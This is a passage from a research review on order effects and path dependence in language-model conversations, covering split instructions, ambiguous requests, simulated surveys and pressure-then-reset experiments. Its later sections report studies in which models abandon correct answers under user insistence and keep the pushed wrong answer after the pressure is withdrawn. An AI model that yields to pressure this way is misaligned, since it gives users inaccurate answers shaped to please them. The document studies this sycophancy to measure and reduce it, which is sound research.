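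Most of the damage came from editing the text's first token, which receives much of the attention in many models. When Armstrong left that token unedited, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B, and no more than 14% of the coupling remained.

But the edit also changed some answers to questions asked on their own, where there was no earlier answer to remove. Sixteen models kept at least 90% of these answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 78%, Qwen3-4B 66% and Qwen3-1.7B 60%. In these three models, the direction seems to encode part of a general tendency to say yes or no, as well as the memory of an earlier answer.

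A coupling near zero means that the edited model answers the second question the same way after a Yes as after a No. That answer can still differ from the clean baseline, which is the answer the unedited model gives when it has been asked nothing else.

Removal is also a poor remedy when the earlier answer ought to matter. Armstrong didn't test the edit on tasks that require consistency, and advises against using it in practice without such tests. The edit also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which users of commercial models don't have. Finally, Armstrong inserted all of the first answers, and an answer that the model writes itself, especially a longer one with reasons, could leave a different trace.

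### Order effects in simulated surveys

Researchers who use language models to imitate survey respondents usually ask many questions, so they have to choose an order. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, tested how much the order matters. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash descriptions of fictional Koreans, asked it all 36 questions in one prompt, and compared its answers on the use of digital services with those from a national survey.

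For the order test, 1,141 personas completed the questionnaire four times, three times in a fixed order and once in a random order that differed for each persona. The fixed-order passes show how often answers change by chance. In the table, the first three columns of numbers give the percentage of users, weighted to match the Korean population, and the last two give the percentage of personas whose answer changed.

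| Service | Real survey | Fixed order | Random order | Changed, fixed to fixed | Changed, fixed to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 69.8 | 33.4 | 60.1 | 13.6 | 32.1 |
| Paid subscriptions | 22.9 | 40.1 | 49.8 | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Generative AI | 13.8 | 41.1 | 46.9 | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| Social networks | 61.4 | 49.5 | 53.2 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Video streaming | 89.2 | 64.1 | 62.7 | 6.2 | 10.3 |
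| Metaverse | 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Up to 14% of personas changed an answer when the question order stayed the same, and up to 32% did when it was random. Without the repeated fixed-order passes, a reader might have attributed the whole 32% to order. For paid subscriptions, random order added only about three points to the share of personas who changed their answer, but it raised the estimated rate by nearly ten points, so the changes must have become more one-sided. For video streaming, more personas changed their answer under random order than between the fixed-order passes, but the changes largely cancelled out.

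Random order didn't reliably make the answers more accurate. It brought the estimate for short videos much closer to the real figure but moved the estimates for subscriptions and generative AI further away. Across eight services, including YouTube and messaging, the average error fell from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points.

The large effect on short videos may come from the neighbouring questions. In the fixed order, the question followed others about streaming and YouTube, and its Korean wording described short videos as a kind of streaming service. The model may have taken the question to exclude what it had just reported, much as people who have been asked about their marriage leave it out when a later question asks about happiness. In a separate experiment, Kim and Cho changed the wording to name YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, and Gemini's rate rose from 31.6% to 76.8%. They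 didn't combine the new wording with a random order, so it isn't clear how much the two effects overlap.

In the Korean experiment, the model reads all 36 questions in one prompt before it answers any of them, so a later question can influence an earlier answer. This can't happen in a conversation that adds one question at a time. The experiment therefore shows that order matters within a prompt, but its figures don't measure how large the effect would be across turns.

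### One conversation or a fresh one for each question

Researchers can avoid carryover by starting a new conversation for every question, and most do. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, reviewed 75 preprints that use models as stand-ins for human participants. Sixty-six collected answers through separate requests, 17 asked for many answers at once, and eight did both. Lam and colleagues found few if any explicit justifications for separate requests. The likely reasons are that earlier studies did the same, older models were limited in handling long prompts, and researchers wanted to avoid question-order effects.

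Asking each question in a fresh conversation takes extra computing and can also remove the relationships between a respondent's answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that if several simulated respondents share the same description and answer each question separately, their answers to different questions combine at random. Two real women in their thirties who differ on one moral question will often differ on related ones. A model can reproduce this pattern only if its earlier answers are in the context or the description supplies the pattern.

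Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models on two American surveys and measured the distance between each real respondent's full set of answers and that of the most similar simulated respondent. Normally the model saw up to three of the respondent's earlier answers. When it saw all of them, the simulated respondents came closer to the real ones in all 12 combinations of model and survey, but they still did worse than a simple statistical model that reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions. Researchers simulating surveys want earlier answers to influence later ones to some extent, but the models do not yet reproduce this influence realistically. Kumagae and Kaneko randomised the order of the questions and, separately, the order of answer options that had no natural sequence, so a fixed order of questions or options does not explain the result.

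Lam and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to imitate 2,012 respondents to a survey in Singapore, asking for all the answers either in a single request or in separate requests. The single request matched the human data about as well as separate requests, or better, and took 3 seconds per simulated respondent instead of 20. Both methods understated how much people's opinions vary. A single request therefore doesn't necessarily reduce overall accuracy, but the study didn't measure the effect of any particular question order.

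Li, Wang and colleagues (*SCBO*, 2026) group related questions in one prompt and deliberately put those they expect to be easy first, so that a correct early answer can help with a harder one. For example, correctly predicting how important religion is to someone may help predict their view of same-sex marriage. Across four surveys and four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this generally improved accuracy and more than halved the number of tokens. But grouping the questions also lets the model use more of the person's real answers to other questions for each prediction, so the improvement can't be attributed to the simulated answers alone. The method also risks spreading errors, because a wrong early prediction becomes evidence for later ones.

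Asking each question in a fresh conversation prevents carryover from other questions, so it suits estimates of the share of people who hold one opinion. Studying how opinions combine within a person requires keeping the earlier answers in the conversation, preferably with the questions in several random orders. Running the same simulated respondents both ways would show how much of the correlation between two answers comes from the description of the person and how much comes from the model reading its own previous answer.

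## The same task information given in different orders

Users may give the facts of a single task over several turns, for example when they remember a requirement late or notice that the model has misunderstood them. To test for path dependence in such cases, researchers give a model the same task information by different routes and compare its final answers.

### Splitting an instruction over several turns

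Most of these tests split a complete instruction into pieces, a design that Laban and Hayashi (2025) introduced in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. In one of their examples, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get to 60. In the split version, the first message only asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and each later message adds one fact. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say 3 hours, but the correct answer is 5.

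Splitting an instruction also rewords it, so Laban and Hayashi added a control that puts all the pieces into one message as a list. They tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. With the list, models kept 95.1% of their score on the original instruction, while with the split version they lost 39% on average. Rewording therefore explains little of the loss. The scoring even favours the split version, because the model can make several attempts and the conversation ends as soon as one is correct.

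The loss came mainly from bad runs. Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times. The score of the better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between the better and worse runs more than doubled. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a gap of about 30 points remained even at temperature zero. Small differences early in a conversation can evidently have large effects later.

A smaller test with the same two models gives better evidence of path dependence. In one version, the user repeats all the earlier facts in every message. In another, the user restates everything once, at the end. The table shows average scores on four tasks:

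| Version | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Split, earlier facts repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Split, everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

A full restatement puts all the facts in the last message, so the model no longer has to collect them from different turns. Even so, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than with the list alone, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower, so something in the earlier conversation was affecting the answer. The cause could be the extra text, the incomplete requests or the model's own premature answers. Separating these requires replaying the conversation with the model's answers replaced.

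### Split instructions on newer models

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* repeats the comparison on GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. In 977 of 2,989 combinations of model and instruction, the model did clearly worse when the instruction was split. For most tasks, "clearly worse" means failing with the split instruction but succeeding with the complete one, and for tasks with graded scores, it means losing at least 10 points out of 100. The count doesn't subtract cases where splitting helped, so the net effect is smaller than one in three. The loss varied with the task and the model, and a high score on complete instructions didn't predict a small loss.

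Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions that require several linked facts. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and several older ones. When the models answered from memory, their average score for word overlap with the correct answer fell by 17%, from 0.230 to 0.190. This is much less than 39%, but the tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are more robust.

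Handa and Azad also gave the models search systems that looked up documents before each answer. The loss was 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far and 16.3% when it used only the latest one. With search, the two routes can lead to different documents, so the model may not end up with the same information. In that case, part of the loss comes from the search system, and a test of path dependence in the model itself would have to keep the documents fixed.

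*TurnFlow* (2026) works in the opposite direction, starting with conversations in which a model consistently failed and putting all the user's facts and constraints into a single prompt. The model could then solve many of the tasks. Selecting failures usually exaggerates this kind of recovery, since some would succeed on a second try anyway. *TurnFlow* reduces this problem by selecting only consistent failures and by checking that the model still solves most of the tasks it had consistently solved before the same change.

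Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains models to wait until they have all the information, then answer as they would if given the complete instruction at once. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. At least in this small model, much of the problem seems to be a habit of answering too early.

### When the first interpretation was wrong

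The tasks in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, which researchers at Meta published in September 2026, start with a request that has several plausible readings, whereas the first message of a split instruction is only incomplete. For example, a user asks for help with a memo for tomorrow's "review", and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, an analysis of why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still sounds like a presentation to the board.

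The main dataset has 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding. The researchers tested two models of 2025, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash, on three versions of the tasks: the full request, a version with the clarified request first, and a version with the ambiguous request first. The table gives the percentage of answers that met the clarified request, and the percentage of explicit constraints that the models followed:

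| Version | Pro, success | Pro, constraints | Flash, success | Flash, constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.2 | 74.3 | 62.3 | 77.9 |
| Clarified first | 50.0 | 74.2 | 55.4 | 75.7 |
| Ambiguous first | 42.8 | 74.1 | 45.7 | 71.8 |

Pro scored 7.2 points lower and Flash 9.7 points lower when they started with the ambiguous request instead of the clarified one. Both models also scored lower on the clarified-first version than on the full version, by 4.2 and 6.9 points respectively, although the clarified-first version gave them no wrong interpretation to abandon. More than a third of each model's total loss therefore came from something other than a wrong first interpretation.

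The researchers also had a judge model score each answer for traces of the abandoned interpretation, which they call *contamination*. In the ambiguous-first version, the results by type of task were:

| Task | Success | Trace score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 |

They suggest that a wrong assumption about tone is easy to edit out, whereas a wrong assumption about a program's inputs affects the program's whole structure. In a separate test of coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases but changed their behaviour in 86.4%. In writing tasks, the models acknowledged the correction in 84.0% of cases and acted on it in 94.3%.

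The traces explain only a small part of the failures. In a comparison of methods, answers based on the unedited conversation succeeded 43.2% of the time and had an average trace score of 0.177, with only 1.2% scoring 2 or more. If the judge gave whole-number scores, at most 18% of the answers contained any trace. Since 57% of the answers failed, at least two thirds of the failures must have had some other cause.

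The trace scores also lack a clean baseline. Memos for engineers and memos for a board share features, so a judge might find "traces" of the board meeting in a memo written only with engineers in mind. The study reports no trace score for the full or clarified-first versions, which would show how often this happens. It also has no control without a clarification, which would show how often the model chooses the abandoned interpretation when nobody corrects it, and therefore how much of that interpretation the clarification removed. A score of 0.256 would mean that the clarification had almost no effect if the uncorrected score were 0.3, but that it removed most of the traces if the uncorrected score were 2.

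The judge was Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the two models tested. It didn't obviously favour itself, since Flash had the higher success rate in every version, and a constant bias would cancel out when comparing versions of the same task. But the trace scores would still be distorted if the judge tended to see the abandoned interpretation in any answer that resembled it.

### Summaries, reasoning and starting again

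*Clarification Is Not Correction* compares several ways of handling the earlier conversation:

| Method | Success | Trace score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited conversation | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| Summary of the conversation | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 44.3% | 0.182 |
| Written record of one current interpretation | 44.6% | 0.295 |

Summaries gave the highest success rate but left more traces than the unedited conversation. In a separate analysis, 62.5% of summaries presented an open question as settled, though only 5% contained the wrong interpretation. Asking the model to keep a list of possible interpretations raised the trace score to 1.029, perhaps because the list kept rejected interpretations in the text.

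The model did better with an explicit *rollback* instruction, which told it to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the trace score fell from 0.100 to zero. But the supplementary experiments had only 200 trials in total. Even with 100 trials in each condition, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be about 6 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

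The researchers also tried to prevent wrong starts. When the model answered directly, it committed to a wrong interpretation in 40% of cases, with a trace score of 1.20. When it listed its assumptions first, these figures fell to 27.3% and 0.82. When it asked a question first, it made no wrong commitments, but the trace score was still 0.40. Under a two-phase policy, the model resolved the ambiguity before writing the answer from scratch, and both figures fell to zero. This result is useful to designers, but it doesn't show that the model can recover from a wrong start, because the model never made one under this policy.

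### Early commitment in terms of probability

*Clarification Is Not Correction* explains the results as *early posterior collapse*. A posterior is a probability updated on evidence. According to this theory, the model should spread its probability over several interpretations while a request is ambiguous, but it behaves as if it were already certain of one.

Suppose the two interpretations of the memo start at even odds, and the clarification is 50 times more likely if the user means a postmortem than if they mean a board meeting. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of a board meeting from 0.50 to 0.02. If the model had instead started at 0.99, the same clarification would lower the probability only to 0.66. If it had started at exactly 1, no clarification could lower the probability.

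However, early confidence alone doesn't explain the traces. A user who says the memo is for an engineering postmortem gives much stronger evidence than 50 to 1. If the evidence is 10,000 to 1, even a model that gave its first interpretation a probability of 0.99 should lower it to about 0.01. To keep that interpretation, the model would have to be completely certain of it, give the clarification too little weight, or carry the interpretation forward in some other way, such as by editing a draft it has already written.

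The researchers infer the model's probabilities from the traces in its answers, so the same traces can't independently confirm the theory. Their other evidence is mixed. When the models reasoned step by step, their reasoning settled on the wrong interpretation in only 7.5% of cases. A more direct test would copy the conversation after the ambiguous message, ask an open-weight model which interpretation the user means, and read the probability it assigns to each. If the theory is right, the model's answers after the clarification should show more traces on tasks where it was more confident in its early interpretation.

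The researchers concede that recency may account for part of the order effect. A simple recency effect should work the other way, since the clarification comes last in the ambiguous-first version and should get extra weight. The nine models in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic experiment did discount their earlier preferences in this way. Recency could still lower success if the model concentrates on the correction and neglects other parts of the original request. Pro's constraint scores hardly changed, which offers little support for this explanation, but Flash's were 3.9 points lower in the ambiguous-first version than in the clarified-first version.

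### Offering the possible answers one at a time

Users can also present answer options gradually. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade Diagnostic Reasoning*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions from two medical benchmarks and a set of difficult cases from *JAMA* journals. The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong one. If it chooses correctly, the user presents another wrong option and asks it to either keep its answer or switch. This continues until the model switches or the options run out.

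In another test, the first choice is between a wrong answer and "None of the above". If the model correctly chooses "None of the above", the user offers either the right answer or another wrong one. These are the results of both tests for four of the models on the *JAMA* cases, in percent:

| Model | Correct, all options at once | Correct at every turn | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
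|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 76.2 | 92.9 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 52.5 | 94.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.2 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.7 | 12.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 |

GPT-5.2's score fell only slightly when the options came one at a time, and it usually distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. Qwen3-32B switched to right and wrong suggestions equally often. It scored 12.8%, close to the 12.5% that three coin tosses would give, and 5.9% on the questions with four turns, where four tosses would give 6.25%. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions had almost the same scores. These three models were probably not weighing the options in this format, so their large drops in score are weak evidence of a lasting effect of the conversation.

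Guo and colleagues call the average loss of 14 to 17 points a "conversation tax", but the scoring accounts for some of it. When the model sees all the options at once, it has to be right only once, whereas in the conversation it has to be right at every turn. A model that chose correctly 81% of the time at each of three turns, independently of its earlier choices, would get through all three in only 53% of conversations. GPT-4o scored about the same, so its score could arise without path dependence. The conversation also ends at the first wrong switch, so the model cannot return to the correct answer. To measure path dependence, the user would have to present every option regardless of the model's choices and then ask for a final answer, so that final answers could be compared across different orders.

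The models were worse at sticking with "None of the above" while the user suggested one wrong answer after another. GPT-5.2 kept that answer in 49.0% of the *JAMA* cases. It is unclear how much of this is due to the conversation because, for all 17 models, the published single-question baselines for this test are identical to the accuracy figures, which is probably an error.

### Reordering evidence in a single prompt

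Some order effects occur without any earlier turns. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (May 2026) tested 18 models that accept both text and images. They shuffled answer options, passages of evidence, ranked documents, sets of images, or mixtures of text and images. They presented each item in six orders and counted a *flip* if the model gave at least two different answers.

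Averaged over the five kinds of material, the flip rate was 13% for Gemini-Pro 3.1, 17% for Claude Opus 4.7, 19% for ChatGPT 5.5 and 62% for Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, the smallest model. Stronger models generally flipped less, but all were affected. The flip rate rises with the number of orders tested, because each additional order is another chance to find a different answer.

Like Kim and Cho, Paruchuri and colleagues also checked how often answers change when the order stays the same. They sent the same prompt six times to two Gemini models at temperature zero:

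| Material and model | Flips, same order | Flips, different orders |
|---|---|---|
| Medical images, Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 3% | 10% |
| Medical images, Gemini-Flash 3 | 10% | 14% |
| Medical text, Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% | 20% |
| Medical text, Gemini-Flash 3 | 15% | 21% |

Order had an effect in all four cases, but most of Flash's flips also occurred without reordering. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, random variation accounted for most flips. The 18-model flip rates therefore include some random variation.

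Some questions depended on the order of the information. In one image dataset, 52 of 70 questions referred to the position of an image, so the researchers excluded them from the main analysis.

Reordering had almost no effect on some tasks and a large effect on others. When a request clearly called for one software tool, changing the order of the tool descriptions produced no flips in 200 items. On a harder set of requests, the flip rate was 52% for Gemini-Pro and 55% for Gemini-Flash. Reordering the worked examples in a prompt changed at most 0.5% of answers to school arithmetic problems, but 32% to 54% of answers to programming tasks. The arithmetic problems have a single correct answer, while many different programs can solve the same task.

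Paruchuri and colleagues also tried reordering the turns of conversations, but left these tests out of their main results. On one benchmark, accuracy was only 0.7% in the original order, which made the flip rate meaningless. On artificial conversations built from question-answering datasets, Gemini-Pro and Gemini-Flash flipped in 8.5% to 18.5% of cases. This overlaps with the 3% to 15% of cases in which the same models flipped on the medical questions when the order didn't change.

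## Applying pressure and then withdrawing it

The order experiments keep all the information in the conversation and change only how it is presented. In Shnaidman's September 2026 experiment, a user instead pushes the model towards an answer and then withdraws the pressure. This is the most direct test of hysteresis in language models so far.

### The protocol

Each item is a multiple-choice question with a correct answer and one wrong answer that the user will argue for. A fixed random procedure picks the wrong answer in advance, so it is the same for every model. Shnaidman took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects. The seven open-weight models come from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 families and have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Testing each model on both benchmarks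 gives 14 model-benchmark pairs.

In the clean conversation, the user asks the question once. In the pressured one, the user first suggests that an incorrect option might be the answer, then claims to be pretty sure of it, and finally insists that it is definitely correct. Each message repeats the question, and the model answers each time. In a fourth message, the user hesitantly suggests ignoring the earlier preference, and the model answers again. The experiment then applies one of nine recovery operations and scores only the answer that follows.

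Shnaidman calculates the residual gap from that answer and the clean one, but a small gap alone isn't enough for a pair to count as recovered. Under the strict rule, five conditions must hold on average over the 500 questions:

- The gap lies between −0.025 and +0.025.
- Accuracy is at most 1 percentage point below the clean level.
- The probability of the correct answer is at most 0.025 below the clean level.
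- Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options, is at most 0.1 above the clean level.
- The probability of the model's top option is at most 0.1 below the clean level.

The last two conditions exclude a model that loses its preference for the pushed answer only because it has become unsure about everything.

| Operation | What the model reads before the final answer | Pairs recovered |
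|---|---|---|
| Reset request | Full history, then a request to ignore the earlier preference | 2 of 14 |
| Retraction | Full history, then the user's admission of having been wrong | 2 of 14 |
| System reset | Full history, with a warning about user pressure in the system prompt | 2 of 14 |
| Self-check | Full history, then an instruction to verify the answer internally | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | A short summary that omits the wrong claim, then the question | 11 of 14 |
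| Rebuilt task | The question, with a note that excludes earlier user claims | 12 of 14 |
| Truncation | Only a reset request with the question | 14 of 14 |
| Deletion | Only the question | 14 of 14 |

The ninth operation keeps the full history and adds trusted evidence. Shnaidman reports it separately.

In the table, results differ sharply between operations that leave the pressure in the transcript and those that remove it. The prompt after deletion is word for word the clean prompt, so deletion's perfect score isn't an experimental finding. Truncation is a real test, but only of whether the wording of the reset request changes answers by itself. The average gap after a reset request with no earlier pressure was −0.002, so the wording doesn't change them.

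The summary and the rebuilt task never state the wrong answer, so the wrong answer can't have directly caused the three failures with the summary or the two with the rebuilt task. Rewording a prompt may be enough to cause a failure, because the tolerance of 1 percentage point is only five questions out of 500, which is less than the sampling error when many answers change in both directions. The counts also don't show how close each pair came to passing, and a retraction could remove most of the pressure's effect and still fail.

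### How much of the shift remains

A more informative measure is the share of the shift that survives the reset request:

share left = (p after reset − p clean) / (p under pressure − p clean)

The table applies this formula to Shnaidman's average probabilities for the pushed answer. Each sequence of three numbers gives the probability in the clean conversation, after the strongest pressure, and after the reset request.

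| Model | TruthfulQA | Share left | MMLU-Pro | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.166 → 0.897 → 0.665 | 68% | 0.091 → 0.925 → 0.726 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.096 → 0.926 → 0.107 | 1% | 0.081 → 0.971 → 0.343 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.076 → 0.933 → 0.113 | 4% | 0.084 → 0.957 → 0.356 | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.105 → 0.826 → 0.352 | 34% | 0.091 → 0.915 → 0.750 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.126 → 0.852 → 0.068 | −8% | 0.085 → 0.972 → 0.267 | 21% |
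| Gemma-2-2B | 0.146 → 0.862 → 0.628 | 67% | 0.099 → 0.887 → 0.833 | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.087 → 0.239 → 0.096 | 6% | 0.078 → 0.675 → 0.352 | 46% |

Susceptibility to pressure and failure to recover from it are different properties. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B shifted more under pressure than Mistral-7B, but it then returned almost completely to its clean average, while Mistral-7B kept a third of its shift. Gemma-2-9B also recovered well, partly because the pressure had barely moved it. Every model kept a larger share of its shift on MMLU-Pro than on TruthfulQA.

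Although the reported count of recoveries after a reset request is two, only Gemma-2-9B on TruthfulQA meets the strict rule as written. Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA was the only other pair with a gap within 0.025 of zero, but its accuracy was 3.4 points below its clean level. The second recovery in the count is probably Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, which fails the rule because it overshot to a gap of −0.058.

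Averages also hide changes on individual questions. After the reset, Qwen2.5-7B got 10.2% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong that it had answered correctly in the clean conversation, and got 6.8% right that it had answered incorrectly, so its average gap of 0.011 doesn't mean that every answer went back to what it was. On MMLU-Pro, the same model gave the pushed answer an average probability of 0.343 after the reset and made it the top choice on 35% of questions. The similarity of these two figures suggests that the model was nearly certain on most questions. If so, the gap comes mainly from a minority of questions on which the model stayed with the pushed answer, rather than from a moderate shift on all of them.

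### Removing the pressure one message at a time

For five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the pressure messages step by step and kept the final reset request:

| Pressure messages left in the transcript | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Weak, medium and strong | 0.462 |
| Weak and medium | 0.408 |
| Weak | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

A single tentative suggestion left 60% of the full gap, even though the user had asked the model to ignore it. This figure comes from pairs that were among the worst cases, so it doesn't describe all seven models.

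Removing the strong message reduced the gap by 0.054, removing the medium one reduced it by another 0.130, and removing the weak one eliminated the remaining 0.277. The weak message did not necessarily have the most influence, because the strong message was always removed first, while the other two still supported the same answer. If the messages largely duplicate each other, whichever one is removed last will appear the most important. Kawada and Kellis found a similar redundancy when a tool repeated the same report eight times and the answer moved no further than it had after the first.

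### Adding the right answer

In the trusted-evidence condition, the whole history stays in place, and the last message adds a passage that supports the correct answer. Shnaidman generated these passages from the benchmarks' reference material. Average accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% under a plain reset request. The model followed the pushed answer on 4.3% of questions, down from 41.2%, and the average gap fell from 0.303 to −0.055.

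This shows that models can still change their answers after earlier pressure, but it doesn't show that they return to the clean baseline. On MMLU-Pro, the models answered about 37% of questions correctly in clean conversations, 22% after pressure and a reset request, and 90% when given the evidence passage. A model could reach that last score by copying the answer from the passage.

A separate retrieval experiment supports this reading. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) collected trivia questions that four open-weight models had answered wrongly twice, and then gave the models one sentence from a document about each question. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, while the best sentences without the answer corrected 2% to 12%.

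### What the controls rule out

The pressured conversation differs from the clean one in several ways besides the pressure, and Shnaidman ran a control for each.

A conversation in which the user applies pressure and then withdraws it is longer than one without pressure, and the extra length could itself change the model's answers. In a control conversation with the same number of turns, the user gave neutral reminders to be factual instead of arguing for an answer. The average gap in the control was −0.007, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

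Confident repetition doesn't push models towards errors in general. When the user insisted on the correct answer instead, that answer had an average probability of 0.755 after the reset, and the usual wrong answer had only 0.053. But repetition probably does shift models towards whichever answer the user argued for, even after the reset. The 0.755 compares with an accuracy of at most 64% in clean conversations, since 37% of the questions were answered correctly after wrong-answer pressure and a reset, and another 27% only in the clean conversation.

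Some wrong options are tempting from the start, so Shnaidman sorted the questions by the pushed answer's probability in the clean conversation. In the lowest third, that probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.23 after pressure and a reset. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the wrong option being tempting.

The control for mere mention has the most interesting results. Here the wrong answer appears in the conversation without any insistence, and the same reset request follows:

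| What came before the reset request | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.002 |
| A quoted claim, with a warning not to treat it as evidence | 0.046 |
| A statement that the option is unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| A remark that some people mention the option | 0.165 |
| Three messages of pressure | 0.303 |

Even a statement that an option is wrong made the models more likely to choose it. A neutral remark produced a gap of 0.165, more than half the 0.303 that insistence produced. Shnaidman concludes that mere mention isn't enough to explain the main effect, and it doesn't explain the effect's full size. But the remark occurs once and the model merely acknowledges it, while the pressure occurs three times and the model answers the question after each message. The difference between the gaps could therefore come from insistence, from repetition, or from the model's own answers.

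The last control checks whether the model just repeats a letter. After pressure and a reset, Shnaidman gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the same options under shuffled letters. On TruthfulQA, the model chose the old letter 22.8% of the time, close to the 22.4% expected by chance, but chose the pushed answer under its new letter 54.8% of the time. The residue thus follows the content of the answer. Shuffling did help a little. The model had chosen the pushed answer 73% of the time under the original letters, and shuffling raised its accuracy from 6% to 18%, still far below its clean level.

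### The model's own answers

Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the user's insistence from the effect of the model's earlier answers. By the time of the reset, the transcript contains several answers that the model gave under pressure or just after it. If most of them match the answer the user pushed, the model may keep giving that answer to be consistent, even if the user's messages have no effect.

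There is evidence that an answer already in the transcript can have this effect. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) inserted a moral verdict that the model rarely gave into the transcript, then asked again without pushback. A model with no memory would usually return to its normal verdict. On average, nine commercial models returned at only 53% of the memoryless rate when the verdict stood alone, and at about 40% when a written justification came with it. An assistant that gives in and explains why may therefore be harder to bring back to its original answer than one that replies with a single letter, as in Shnaidman's test.

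Scoring a single letter raises a second problem. The self-check operation instructs the model to verify the answer internally, but the score is the probability of the next token, so the model cannot write out any checking. Its 3 recoveries out of 14 show the effect of an instruction to verify, which is much weaker than actual verification.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that Qwen3-4B corrected far more of its wrong answers when it could write a longer reply before its final choice. The user objected to the model's multiple-choice answer without giving a reason. With at most 96 tokens for the reply, the model corrected 12% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The share of right answers it abandoned rose less, from 8% to 14%.

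A letter-only test can also understate how often a model abandons right answers. OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when Lee made it answer immediately, but it abandoned 20% of its right answers when it could reply in full. Full replies could therefore make the residual gaps in Shnaidman's test either smaller or larger. That test also didn't let the models think in writing before answering, as the strongest models now normally do.

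### Pushback and its matched control

Most pushback tests end without withdrawing the pressure. The user objects to an answer, and the researcher counts how often the model changes it. These tests don't measure hysteresis, but they show what researchers have to hold constant when they measure pressure.

Models sometimes change an answer merely because someone asks again. Huang and Zhang therefore replay each conversation twice, once with the line of pushback and once with only that line deleted:

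effect of pushback = p(answer changes, with the line) − p(answer changes, without it)

On the longer arithmetic problems, the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer without any pushback reached 26%. Anyone who simply counted changed answers would have wrongly attributed all of these changes to the user.

Huang and Zhang studied eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, in about 760,000 replays. They used 240 short moral stories to compare users who state the opposite opinion with users who only question the answer. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01 across the ten models in the main comparison. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5-mini changed its answer by 38 percentage points, but a mild challenge raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had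 the larger effect, 22 points against 13. A model's resistance to one form of pressure is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to another, and the same may be true of recovery.

The effect also depends on how consistent the model's answers are when it is asked the same question repeatedly. An opposing opinion raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer by 92 points on the ten stories where its repeated answers were most divided, compared with 17.5 points on those where all 21 of its answers had agreed. This could be one reason Shnaidman's models kept more of the shift on MMLU-Pro, where they answered fewer questions correctly.

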